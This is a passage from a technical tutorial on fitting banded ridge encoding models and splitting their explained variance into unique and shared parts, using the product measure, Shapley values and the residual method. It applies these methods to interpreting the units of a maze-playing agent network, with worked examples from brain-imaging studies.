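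We also have to decide how to standardise the activations. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted models to brain responses from 66 people aged 5 to 22 who had watched two animated films, and standardised the responses separately in the training and test sets. That is reasonable for a scanner, whose baseline can drift, but a network's baseline doesn't. If a unit is more active in new mazes than the model predicts, the model has missed something, and standardising the test activations separately would hide the error.

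Cross-validation folds should keep neighbouring time steps together. If single time steps were assigned to folds at random, almost every validation time step would have a near-copy in the training data. A model that had memorised the training data would then score well, and the search would choose penalties that are too small. The Gallant Lab tutorial divides 3,600 training samples into 12 continuous runs of 300 and holds out one run at a time. Huang and colleagues used blocks of 20 time points, or 16 seconds, and never let a block span both films. In their results, one difference between age groups was statistically significant with blocks of 20 time points but not with blocks of 16 time points.

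For the maze agent, the natural block is a whole episode, or a whole maze if the claim is about new mazes.

Some units respond to what happened a few steps earlier. Brain researchers account for the slow response of blood oxygen by adding delayed copies of each feature, and the same method may be necessary for a network with memory. The copies multiply the number of columns. Huang and colleagues started with 198 features and had 594 with three delays.

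Nuisance features go into the model as their own feature space. Huang and colleagues included a column recording which film was playing, to absorb any difference in average activity between the two films. They set this column to zero in the test data, so it did not add to R².

The search, refit and scoring then work as they do with a single λ, except that each candidate is a set of penalties, and each unit gets the set that best predicts its validation data.

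With little data, a single test set gives an unreliable score. Huang and colleagues had only 980 time points per person, so they divided them into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set. Each time, they chose the penalties by cross-validation within the other four parts. Researchers who can generate new episodes at will have less need for this procedure.

### Searching for the penalties

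Trying every combination of penalties soon becomes infeasible as the number of feature spaces grows. With 20 candidate values per space, three spaces need 8,000 combinations and 22 spaces need about 4 × 10²⁸. In ordinary ridge regression, a single λ adds the same amount to every eigenvalue of XᵀX, so a computer can find the eigenvalues once and reuse them for every λ. Banded ridge can't use this shortcut because unequal penalties change the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues.

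Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer two solutions. Random search divides the penalties into an overall strength μ and a set of proportions γᵢ that add up to 1:

μ = 1 / Σᵢ(1/λᵢ)  and  γᵢ = μ/λᵢ

A space with a larger γᵢ has a lighter penalty. For the maze unit, μ is about 20, and γ is 0.9975 for the goal features and 0.0025 for the image features. The computer draws a random set of proportions γᵢ and rescales the features to match. This turns the problem into ordinary ridge regression, so the shortcut works again. The computer can then test every μ for every unit with little extra computation before drawing the next set.

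The draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter controls how even the proportions tend to be. At 1, all sets are equally likely. Smaller values make it more likely that a few spaces have nearly all the weight.

The concentration matters when the spaces differ greatly in size. With two spaces and a concentration of 1, there is a 7% chance that at least one of 20 draws puts the image features' γ within a factor of two of 0.0025. With a concentration of 0.1, the chance is about 55%. The tutorial uses 20 draws to keep the example fast and recommends more for better results, especially with many spaces. Huang and colleagues used 500 draws for their three main spaces and the film column.

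Gradient descent starts from one set of penalties. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each penalty would affect the cross-validation error, accounting for the resulting change in the fitted weights, and moves the penalties in the direction that lowers the error. It adjusts the logarithms of the penalties, which keeps the penalties positive and makes it easier to search values that span many orders of magnitude.

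The two methods suit different problems. Random search does its most demanding calculation once for all units, but the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the number of spaces. In gradient descent, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of units, while the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of spaces. Random search was faster on all three fMRI datasets tested, which had 2, 4 and 22 spaces and more than 73,000 voxels each. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend starting with random search, then using gradient descent to refine the penalties for the best-predicted units. This refinement also corrects a bias in random search, because the Dirichlet draws favour some proportions over others.

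A third approach, described in *Exploring an EM-algorithm for banded regression in computational neuroscience* (Fuglsang, Madsen and colleagues, 2024), estimates the variance of each group's weights directly from the training data, without cross-validation. The algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and updating the variances until both stop changing. In a simulation with three groups of 64 features, where only two of the groups affected the response, it shrank the third group's weights almost to zero, whereas ordinary ridge regression didn't. The result depended on an assumption about how large the variances were likely to be, and some settings shrank the irrelevant group too little. Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that fitting without cross-validation raises the risk of overfitting.

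### The kernel form and the Himalaya package

When there are more features than samples, a different form of the calculation is cheaper. The formula for b requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every feature. The Gallant Lab tutorial has 1,705 category features and 6,555 motion-energy features, each at four delays, which makes 33,040 columns for only 3,600 samples. The kernel form replaces that matrix with one that has a row and a column for every sample. In ordinary ridge regression, the steps are

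K = XXᵀ,  w = (K + λI)⁻¹y,  b = Xᵀw

where I is the identity matrix and K, the kernel, measures how similar the features are at each pair of moments. Banded ridge regression uses one kernel per space and adds them in the proportions γᵢ. The predictions are the same as in the standard form. Huang and colleagues had fewer features than training samples, 594 against about 770, so they used the standard form.

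Gallant Lab's *Himalaya* is a free Python package that implements both forms. The latest release is 0.4.11, and the lab describes the package as stable and says it takes particular care to keep old code working. The package runs on CPUs and GPUs, including Apple GPUs, though results on Apple GPUs may be slightly less precise. For several feature spaces, a flowchart in Gallant Lab's *Model descriptions* recommends BandedRidgeCV when there are more samples than features and MultipleKernelRidgeCV when there are more features than samples. Fitting the tutorial's model takes about six minutes on a GPU and can take more than an hour without one.

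### How the fit drops feature spaces

The search can effectively remove a feature space from the model by raising its penalty until its weights are almost zero. This happens when the features in that space don't help to predict the validation data, or only repeat what another space provides, because a higher penalty then keeps them from fitting noise without making the predictions worse. Dupré la Tour and colleagues call this feature-space selection, and the selected spaces can differ from unit to unit.

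One test of banded ridge regression used brain recordings from one person who watched several short films in a scanner. The recordings covered 85,483 voxels, with 3,572 time points for training and 807 for testing. The models used 22 feature spaces, which ranged from movement in the picture to the meaning of the speech. Banded ridge regression predicted the test data better than ordinary ridge regression fitted to all 22 spaces together, and better than a model that used only the best space for each voxel.

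To count how many spaces a model effectively used, they took each space's share ρᵢ of the explained variance, calculated with a method called the product measure and scaled so that the shares added up to 1. The effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ ρᵢ log ρᵢ)

If k spaces contribute equally, the effective rank is k. Two spaces with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an effective rank of about 1.4. Among voxels with an R² above 0.05, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the effective rank were 2.4 and 10.3 under ordinary ridge regression, and 1.0 and 3.7 under banded ridge regression.

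A shorter list of spaces is easier to interpret but not necessarily correct. The better predictions show that the extra spaces in the ordinary ridge model weren't helping, but the brain may not use the spaces in the shorter list.

Results from visual cortex give stronger evidence that the selection can be right. In Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues' film data, movement correlates with meaning because different kinds of objects and actions tend to move differently. A model with only the semantic features, the labels for objects and actions, therefore predicted activity in low-level visual areas significantly. Taken alone, that result would suggest that these areas represent meaning. The joint banded model used only the motion-energy features there, only the semantic features in areas that respond to meaning, and both in other visual areas. This pattern agrees with what other experiments have shown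 about early visual areas.

The maze agent raises the same problem, with the goal in place of meaning and the sight of red in place of movement. But for an artificial network, there is rarely earlier research to check the answer against.

### Why a dropped space may still matter

Feature-space selection is unreliable when two spaces are nearly identical. Dupré la Tour and colleagues simulated a response using three spaces, two of which were exact copies. The banded model kept both copies in some repetitions, only the first in others, and only the second in the rest. All three choices had similar cross-validation scores.

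If two columns are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. For any given sum, the total penalty is lowest when each weight is proportional to 1/λ for its column, and that minimum depends only on 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. Penalties of 20 and 20 therefore give the same predictions as penalties of 10 and infinity, but the first pair divides the credit equally, while the second gives all of it to one column. Both pairs get the same cross-validation score, so the outcome depends on details such as where gradient descent starts or which proportions the random search draws.

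Distance to the coin and distance to the end of the level nearly coincide in the CoinRun training levels, so a fit with a separate space for each might drop the coin-distance space and keep the other. That would look like evidence that the agent ignores the coin, but another run of the same search could drop the end-of-level space instead. According to Gallant Lab's *Changelog*, Himalaya's random search has begun with equal proportions since version 0.3.1. This gives every search the same starting point, but it doesn't solve the problem when the data don't distinguish the spaces.

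Repeating the search with different random seeds and concentration settings can reveal the problem. If the dropped space changes from run to run, the researcher should report that the data don't separate the two spaces. A stable choice is only limited evidence that they do, because every run could share the same bias. Regressing one space on the other, as in the planning stage, is a more direct check.

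A space can also drop out of the fit because its effect is small and spread over many features. Suppose the 4,000 image features accounted for 1% of a unit's variance, with the same noise and number of moments as before. Even with the best penalty, they would add only about 0.0004 to R², which the search could easily miss. Ten goal features with the same true effect would add about 0.009. A fit that keeps the goal space and drops the input space may therefore reflect the sizes of the two spaces more than what the unit encodes.

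### What changes for an artificial network

Data are usually much easier to collect from a network than from a brain. Using 80,000 moments instead of 8,000 in the earlier example would raise the amount the image features add to R² from 0.125 to 0.227, close to their true share of 0.25, and the choice of penalty would matter less. The moments need to come from many episodes, because a thousand consecutive frames contain far less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

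A large sample usually rules out the kernel form. A kernel for one million moments would have a trillion entries, whereas the standard form needs only a 4,010 by 4,010 matrix for the goal and image features.

Many networks also have no measurement noise. Brain researchers repeat a stimulus to measure how much of the response is reproducible, since no model of the stimulus can predict the rest. The Gallant Lab tutorial has ten repetitions of its test clips, and only 6,849 of the 84,038 voxels pass its threshold of 0.1 for the reproducible share of the variance. A network without random components gives identical activations for the same inputs and starting state, so all of the variance is explainable in principle. If a model of a unit in such a network has an R² of 0.5, the unexplained half of the variance comes from missing features or from relationships that a linear model can't capture.

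The "noise" in the regression is then a systematic error that may differ between mazes, so penalties that suit the training mazes may not suit new ones. This is another reason to hold out whole mazes during the search.

A researcher also has to choose whether to predict a layer's units or their principal components. Fitting every unit keeps the results tied to parts of the network that the researcher can later alter. Principal component analysis can turn the layer's activations into a smaller number of uncorrelated signals, ordered by variance. Gradient descent then takes less compute, and a goal signal spread weakly over hundreds of units may be easier to see in one component. If all the fits use the same penalties, predicting every component and converting back gives exactly the same predictions as fitting the units directly, but this no longer holds if each target has its own penalties.

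Principal components can also mix goal and scene signals that are separate in individual units. Suppose one unit follows only the goal, another follows only the scene, and the two have equal variance. If goal and scene are at all correlated in the data, the components are the sum and the difference of the two units, so each component mixes goal and scene equally.

Discarding the small components is riskier still. The two made-up units from earlier have activations g + 7s and s, where g is the goal and s is the scene. Their second principal component has only 0.04% of the total variance, but 98% of that variance comes from the goal. Shimizu and colleagues kept enough components to retain 95% of the variance, which is a sensible way to compress features used as predictors. If the same rule were applied to these two units as targets, it would discard the second component.

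## Splitting the explained variance into unique and shared parts

A joint model gives each unit one R² for all the feature spaces together. To divide it, researchers also fit models on some of the spaces and compare the scores. With a goal space G and an input space I, they need three models: one on G, one on I and one on both. The formulas are

unique to goal = R²(G, I) − R²(I)

unique to input = R²(G, I) − R²(G)

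shared = R²(G) + R²(I) − R²(G, I)

where R²(G, I) is the joint model's score on held-out data. Unique variance is what the joint model loses when the researcher removes one space. Shared variance is what either space could account for alone, so adding the two separate scores counts it twice. The three parts always add up to the joint R².

The maze unit that depends only on the goal has an R² of 0.64 with the goal alone and 0.52 with redness alone. A joint model also has an R² of 0.64, because redness adds nothing once the goal is in the model. The goal's unique variance is therefore 0.12, redness has no unique variance, and the remaining 0.52 is shared. Redness's lack of unique variance corrects the impression that the unit detects red. But the partition attributes only 0.12 uniquely to the goal, although only the goal and noise drive the unit.

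A space's unique variance is the full model's score minus the score of the model without that space. It is easy to subtract the wrong score. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print a formula that subtracts the space's own score instead. This is apparently a slip in the notation, but anyone who copied it would swap the two unique parts and again mistake the maze unit for a red detector.

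### The same unit in two datasets

The size of each part depends on the data as well as the unit. Take a unit with the activation

activation = 0.6 × goal + 0.3 × input + noise

where the goal, the input and the activation each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise is independent of both features. Let ρ be the correlation between goal and input. With plenty of data, the joint R² is 0.6² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × ρ. The unit's correlation is 0.6 + 0.3ρ with the goal and 0.3 + 0.6ρ with the input, and squaring these gives the R² of each space alone.

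At ρ = 0.5, R² is 0.63 for the joint model, 0.5625 for the goal alone and 0.36 for the input alone. The goal's unique variance is 0.27, the input's is 0.0675, and the shared variance is 0.2925. A researcher could reasonably call this mainly a goal unit.

Now suppose the correlation in the data is 0.9, and the noise is reduced to keep the total variance at 1. The joint R² rises to 0.774, but the goal's unique variance falls to 0.068 and the input's to 0.017. The shared part is 0.689, or 89% of the explained variance. The weights are still 0.6 and 0.3, yet the same researcher would now conclude that the data barely separate the two explanations.

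In this two-feature case, a feature's unique variance is its squared weight times (1 − ρ²), so comparing unique variance between datasets is risky when their correlations may differ. Suppose a researcher records the maze agent early and late in training. If the trained agent walks straight to its target, its view will correlate more strongly with its goal, and the goal's unique variance will fall in every unit even if no weights have changed. The ratio between the two unique parts is steadier. It equals the squared ratio of the weights, so it is 4 to 1 at both correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, however, both parts are so small that errors in the held-out scores could easily obscure the ratio.

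Even the unit that depends only on the goal has a large shared part, so a large shared part doesn't mean that a unit mixes goal and input. How large the shared part seems also depends on what a researcher divides it by. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used two feature spaces to predict the brain activity of seven people listening to stories. One held activations from the language model LLaMA2-7B, and the other held the words' scores on 65 properties of meaning. The activations alone explained 0.039 of the variance, the property scores 0.028, and both together 0.039. The shared part, 0.028, was 71% of what the activations explained but 98% of what the property scores explained.

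### Three or more feature spaces

Adding a nuisance space N produces seven parts: three unique ones, three that a pair of spaces shares, and one that all three share. One formula of each kind is enough, because the others follow from swapping the letters:

unique to goal = R²(G, I, N) − R²(I, N)

shared by goal and input only = R²(G, N) + R²(I, N) − R²(N) − R²(G, I, N)

shared by all three = R²(G) + R²(I) + R²(N) − R²(G, I) − R²(G, N) − R²(I, N) + R²(G, I, N)

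Suppose a unit only counts steps. Its activation has a correlation of 0.8 with elapsed time, which has a correlation of 0.9 with progress towards the goal. The input is unrelated to either. A split between only goal and input would attribute 52% of the unit's variance uniquely to the goal. With elapsed time included as the nuisance space, the goal's unique share drops to zero, the 52% is shared between goal and time, and another 12% is unique to time.

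The number of models grows exponentially with the number of feature spaces. Each of m spaces can be in a model or out of it, so there are 2^m − 1 models, excluding the empty one. Three spaces need 7 models, five need 31, and 22 need more than four million. The explained variance splits into the same number of parts, so nobody could interpret the result for 22 spaces even with unlimited computing power.

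Researchers who only want to control for nuisances can keep the nuisance space N in every model. They can then use four scores, R²(N), R²(G, N), R²(I, N) and R²(G, I, N), to calculate the unique parts for goal and input and the variance that only those two share. Shimizu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study the variance that word meaning explained beyond sound and grammar. They measured how much of it a speech model's activations could also explain.

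Another shortcut is to calculate only the unique parts. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* (2021) fitted six models for five spaces, one with all the spaces and five that each left out a different space. It subtracted the five unique parts from the full model's score and reported the remainder as a single non-unique part, which explained more variance than any single unique part.

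The split also depends on how finely a researcher divides the features. Kolling and Toneva removed their 65 properties one at a time and measured how much of the variance shared with LLaMA2-7B was lost. The largest loss was about 3%, because the remaining properties carried much of the same information. The separate losses for the 20 properties with the largest effects added up to 17%, but removing all 20 together caused a 27% loss. Similarly, a researcher who enters the target's location, the distance to it and the planned next step as three separate spaces may find that none has much unique variance, even if together the goal features have a lot. A split between goals and inputs should therefore keep all the goal features in one space, at least at first.

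The smaller models can either reuse the joint model's penalties or have their own. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* fitted a joint model on three sets of speech-sound features and reused its penalties in the other models, so that each space received the same shrinkage in every model. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), which predicts brain activity from features extracted from language models, chose a new penalty for every subset.

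Reusing the penalties makes the models more comparable, but it can give badly wrong results when the joint fit has dropped a redundant space. The dropped space keeps its very large penalty in its own model, so its score there is close to zero, and all the shared variance is counted as unique to the other space. In the CoinRun training levels, this could make an arbitrary choice between two nearly identical distances look like strong evidence about the agent's goal. When goal and input features correlate strongly, it seems safer to choose the penalties again for each model.

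### When shared variance is negative

Shared variance can be negative. For example, a unit might have a weight of 0.8 on the goal and −0.5 on the input, in data where the two correlate at 0.6. Such a unit might be active while the agent seeks the red door and less active while red is in view, which would be useful for searching. Its joint R² is 0.64 + 0.25 − 0.48 = 0.41. The goal alone gives an R² of 0.25, and the input alone gives 0.0004. The goal's unique variance is therefore 0.41, the input's is 0.16, and the shared part is −0.16.

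The shared part is negative because the two feature spaces explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, which is called suppression. A diagram of two overlapping circles can't show this, since an overlap can't have a negative area. When the agent seeks the red door, red is usually in view and lowers the activity, so the unit's correlation with the goal is 0.5 instead of 0.8. When red is in view, the agent is usually seeking it, which raises the activity and almost exactly cancels the effect of seeing red. Each feature partly hides the other's effect, so only a model with both can recover the two effects.

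A suppressor effect, in the broader sense, occurs when a feature's weight exceeds its simple correlation with the outcome. According to Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur*, this happens when two features correlate positively but have opposite effects, or correlate negatively but have effects in the same direction, and it is more common than we might expect. Suppressor effects may be common in units that compare the agent's goal with its input, because a comparison needs weights of opposite sign.

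The sign rule alone doesn't guarantee a negative shared part. If w_G and w_I are the weights, then with one feature in each space

shared = (w_G² + w_I²)ρ² + 2w_G w_I ρ

The first term is never negative, while the second is negative under the sign rule. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the terms are 0.721 and −0.720, so they almost cancel. A shared part near zero can therefore mean either that two spaces don't overlap or that they overlap heavily and also suppress each other. The correlation between the features distinguishes the two cases.

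Some researchers clip negative values, replacing them with zero. Clipping the −0.16 would leave unique parts of 0.41 and 0.16, which add up to 0.57 even though the joint model explains only 0.41. It would also make the unit appear to respond to two unrelated things. Clipping the shared part of every unit before averaging over a layer also biases the average upwards, because it removes only the errors that fall below zero.

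Clipping makes more sense for a single model's score. Shimizu and colleagues set negative R² values to zero because they considered negative variance uninterpretable. Suppose the goal alone scores 0.20, an overfitted input model scores −0.05, and the joint model scores 0.20. Without clipping, the goal's unique variance is 0.25, more than the joint model explains, and the shared variance is −0.05, which looks like suppression. Setting the input model's score to zero, which it could have achieved by predicting the mean, removes both problems. A researcher who finds negative shared variance should therefore first check that neither separate model has a negative score.

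Negative unique variance means that adding the feature space made predictions on held-out data worse. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* corrected its R² values for biases that could otherwise produce nonsensical variance parts.

A regression that allows no negative weights can't capture suppression between positively correlated features that have opposite effects. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) used this kind of regression in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* to compare networks with the brain, based on how differently each one responds to every pair of scenes. The restriction may suit measures of difference, but for the unit above, it would set the input's weight to zero and reduce the R² from 0.41 to 0.25.

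### The product measure: one share for each space

Shared variance doesn't belong to either space, and with many spaces there are too many shared parts to report. The product measure divides the joint R² into one share per space, using only the joint model. In its original form, for standardised variables, a feature's share is its weight times its correlation with the unit. For the unit with a goal weight of 0.6, an input weight of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two features, the goal's share is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the input's is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The shares add up to the joint R² of 0.63.

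That sum is only guaranteed for least squares on training data. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore redefined the measure so that it also works with ridge penalties and held-out data. If the activations y have a mean of zero in the test data and ŷ is the joint prediction, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Expanding the square gives Σy² − 2Σyŷ + Σŷ². The Σy² cancels against the 1, which leaves

R² = Σŷ(2y − ŷ) / Σy²

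The joint prediction is itself a sum of sub-predictions, one from each space: ŷ = ŷ_G + ŷ_I. Each sub-prediction uses the weights from the joint model. Replacing the ŷ in front of the bracket with this sum splits R² into one term per space, and the share of space j is

share of j = Σŷⱼ(2y − ŷ) / Σy²

The shares add up to the joint R² for any linear model on any data. If the sub-predictions are orthogonal, meaning the products of their values sum to zero, each share equals that sub-prediction's R² on its own. With least squares on training data, the errors are orthogonal to every sub-prediction, so the formula reduces to the original one.

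For example, let the activations at three test moments be −2, 0 and 2. The goal's sub-prediction is −1, 0 and 1, and the input's is 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the joint prediction is −0.5, −1 and 1.5. The bracket (2y − ŷ) is then −3.5, 1 and 2.5, and Σy² is 8. The goal's share is (3.5 + 0 + 2.5)/8 = 0.75. The input's share is (−1.75 − 1 + 1.25)/8 = −0.19, and the total is 0.56. The negative share here means that the input features made the predictions worse, since the goal's sub-prediction alone would have scored 0.75.

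Negative shares can also occur in a perfect model. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give an example with two uncorrelated signals, u and v, of equal size. One feature is u − v, the other is −u + 2v, and the unit's activity is their sum, v. The formula gives u − v a share of −1 and −u + 2v a share of 2. Adding u − v cancels the unwanted u in the other feature, but it also contributes v with the wrong sign. Merging the two feature spaces sometimes solves this problem, but the analysis then no longer separates them. Small negative shares are easier to ignore, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues clip them before calculating the effective rank.

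A space can have a share near zero even when removing it would greatly reduce the explained variance. In the suppression example, the shares are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the goal and −0.5 × −0.02 = 0.01 for the input, yet removing the input would lower the explained variance by 0.16. A researcher who looked only at the product measure would probably discard the input and lose more than a third of the explained variance.

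The shares also depend on how the penalties distribute the weights. For the maze unit that depends only on the goal, least squares with plenty of data gives the goal a share of 0.64 and redness a share of 0. The heavy ridge penalty that spread the weight over both features changes these shares to 0.38 and 0.21, so part of the apparent input signal would come from the penalty.

### Shapley values: averaging over the order of entry

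When researchers add feature spaces to a model one at a time, the first gets credit for everything it shares with the later ones. Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this advantage by averaging each space's contribution over every possible order. For the unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 at a correlation of 0.5, the goal contributes 0.5625 if it enters first and 0.27 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.416. The input contributes 0.36 if it enters first and 0.0675 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.214. The two values add up to 0.63, the variance that the goal and input explain together.

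With two spaces, each space's Shapley value is its unique part plus half of the shared part. With three, it is the unique part, plus half of each part shared with only one other space, plus a third of the part shared by all three. For m spaces, the exact calculation requires the same 2^m − 1 models as the full partition, although researchers can approximate it by sampling random orders in which the spaces are added.

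*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* offers Shapley values as an alternative to unique variance, because about 22% of its explained variance is shared between sets of features. Shapley values divide the shared variance by a convention of fairness, which provides no new evidence about where it came from. The table shows how much this matters for four units, again assuming plenty of data. Each pair of numbers gives the goal first and the input second.

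| Weights | Correlation of goal and input | Unique variance | Shared variance | Product measure | Shapley values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.27, 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45, 0.18 | 0.42, 0.21 |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.07, 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.52, 0.25 | 0.41, 0.36 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.12, 0 | 0.52 | 0.64, 0 | 0.38, 0.26 |
| 0.8, −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41, 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.40, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.08 |

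The main drawback of Shapley values here is that they can assign variance to a feature space that the unit doesn't depend on. The input's share is 0.26 for the unit with weights of 0.8 and 0, although that unit depends only on the goal. The goal would likewise get a share for a unit that responded only to the input. The goal's unique variance would be zero for such a unit, so it is better evidence that a unit depends on the agent's goal.

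### The residual method

Another way to isolate a feature space's contribution is to remove the overlap from the features before predicting the unit. The researcher first predicts the goal features from the input features with a linear regression, then subtracts these predictions from the goal features. The residuals are the part of the goal features that the input features can't linearly predict. A second regression predicts the unit from these residuals.

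With least squares and unlimited data, the result equals the goal's unique variance. In the constructed unit with a correlation of 0.5, the residual goal feature has variance 0.75 and predicts 0.27 of the unit's variance, the same as before.

If the first step uses ridge regression, the penalty shrinks the predictions, so some of the overlap stays in the residuals. For the maze unit that depends only on the goal, the residual method should give redness a unique contribution of zero. But if the penalty shrinks the weight in the first regression by a fifth, the residual redness feature still explains 9% of the unit's variance.

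In *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on simulated data in which they controlled the unique and shared variance. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance, while residual methods tended to underestimate it. The residual method that used least squares in its first step had smaller errors than the one that used ridge regression.

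The researchers then used fMRI recordings of people reading stories. Semantic features, which described the meaning of the words with 985 numbers, predicted activity in areas that process meaning and also in the visual cortex, probably because different words also look different on the screen. When they controlled for the letters on the screen with 26 features, all the methods removed most of the effect in the visual cortex. When they controlled for 4,028 motion-energy features instead, variance partitioning left the least unique variance for meaning, the least-squares residual method left more, and the ridge residual method left the most.

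Schultheiß and colleagues treat a lower estimate in the visual cortex as better because they don't expect that area to represent meaning. That is reasonable, but the true value there is unknown, and a method that underestimated everything would also do well on this test. The ridge residual method underestimated unique variance in the simulations and apparently overestimated it in the brain data, so its error has no predictable direction. Schultheiß and colleagues compared only two spaces at a time, and they say their simulations should also include more complicated relationships between the spaces. For goal and input features, the results favour variance partitioning, particularly when the input space is large.

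The choice of method mattered less in a study by Xu and colleagues. They repeated their analysis of a language model and the visual cortex after making the feature spaces orthogonal, and the results were qualitatively similar to those from ordinary partitioning.

A researcher can also remove the input from the unit's activations and leave the goal features unchanged. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) considers this option for brain recordings but calls it less effective, and instead removes information from the features because that allows more control. Another reason to avoid this option is that subtracting what the input predicts from the activations also removes some of the goal's effect, because the goal and input correlate. In the constructed unit, the unchanged goal feature then explains only 0.20 of the original variance instead of 0.27. At a correlation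 of 0.9, it explains 0.01 instead of 0.07.

### Squared correlations in place of R²

Many studies correlate the predictions with the held-out activations and put the squared correlation, r², into the same formulas instead of R². Kolling and Toneva did this, and the tutorial *The Promises and Pitfalls of Variance Partitioning* recommends it.

For least squares on training data, r² and R² are identical. On held-out data, r² is always at least as high as R², because a correlation ignores errors in the size and average level of the predictions. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a model whose predictions are exactly reversed gets a perfect score unless the researcher checks the sign first. For example, if the activations are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 6, 4 and 2, then R² is −3 but r² is 1.

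A score that ignores the size of predictions can be useful for brain recordings, which may drift. For a network, predictions that are twice as large as they should be in new mazes are a failure, and they lower R². Dupré la Tour and colleagues also prefer R² because it is the score that the product measure can divide.

A few studies also transform the parts. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* reports the square roots of the unique and shared parts, to match the correlations elsewhere in its results. These roots no longer add up to the root of the joint R². For the constructed unit with a correlation of 0.5, the roots are 0.52 for the goal's unique part, 0.26 for the input's and 0.54 for the shared part. They total 1.32, while the root of the joint R² is 0.79. Taking roots also reduces the ratio of the goal's unique part to the input's from 4:1 to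 2:1, and it can't be done when the shared part is negative, because a negative number has no real square root.

*Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* reports how much r falls when a set of features is removed. In one frontal region, removing the features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0 lowered r by 0.045. The same drop in r can correspond to different amounts of variance. A fall in r from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers r² by 0.03, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers it by 0.15. It therefore helps to check whether two published splits used R², r² or r before comparing them.

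### Which measure answers which question

The measures can give different values for the same unit and all be correct, so which one to use depends on the question. The last column gives the number of regressions needed to compute one value when there are m spaces. For Shapley values, that number of regressions gives the values for all the spaces.

| Question | Measure | Regressions |
|---|---|---:|
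| How well do the goal features predict the unit on their own? | R² of the goal space alone | 1 |
| What do the goal features add that no other space in the model can supply? | Unique variance | 2 |
| How much could either goal or input features explain, less any suppression? (two spaces) | Shared variance | 3 |
| How much of the joint model's R² comes through the weights on the goal features? | Product measure | 1 |
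| What do the goal features add on average, over every order of entry? | Shapley value | 2^m − 1 |
| Does the part of the goal that the input can't linearly predict still predict the unit? | Residual method | 2 |

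## Checking that the split is not an artefact

A researcher can apply these formulas correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a unit. A crude description of the input, a leak between training and test data, or a mismatch in the number of features can make the goal appear to explain variance in a unit that doesn't depend on it. Each error has its own symptoms, and a researcher can test for most of these errors without recording new data.

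### Input features that miss part of the input

Suppose a unit depends only on how much red is in view, with a weight of 0.8, and the amount of red correlates with the goal at 0.6. If the model includes the amount of red, the goal has no unique variance. But the researcher may have only an imperfect stand-in, such as the number of red objects. Let α be the share of the true variable's variance that the stand-in captures, and assume that its errors are unrelated to everything else. The goal's unique variance is then

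0.48² × (1 − α)² / (1 − 0.36α)

where 0.48 is the unit's correlation with the goal (0.8 × 0.6). With plenty of data, the split comes out as follows:

| Share of the true input captured (α) | Unique to goal | Unique to input | Shared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 | 0.410 | 0.230 |
| 80% | 0.013 | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| 50% | 0.070 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The false goal share grows quickly as goal and input become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9 and an α of 50%, the goal's unique variance is 0.218 and the input's is 0.019, so a unit that depends only on the input would look like a clear goal unit. In a fully crossed design the correlation is zero, so the false share is also zero, however poor the input features are.

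Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same error with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings. Both rise on hot days, so the link between them should vanish once a regression controls for temperature. They simulated 120 days and replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4 (only 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature). Ice cream sales still predicted drownings, with a partial correlation of 0.33, compared with −0.02 when the regression used recorded temperatures. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false link appeared 92% of the time.

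More data makes this worse, because the false effect stays the same size while a significance test becomes more likely to detect it. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that 7% of tests at the 5% level give a false positive with 30 observations, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8. With 30,000 observations, the rate is 25%, even though the correlations are only 0.2. In a dataset of a million recorded moments, almost any false goal share will be significant, so it is more useful to ask how poor the input features would have to be to produce that share.

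Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent measurement error explicitly and can show how reliable a measure must be for a conclusion to hold. With one feature in each space, a short formula does the same job. The goal effect could be entirely false if the input feature captured only this share of the true input's variance:

α = r_I × r_GI / r_G

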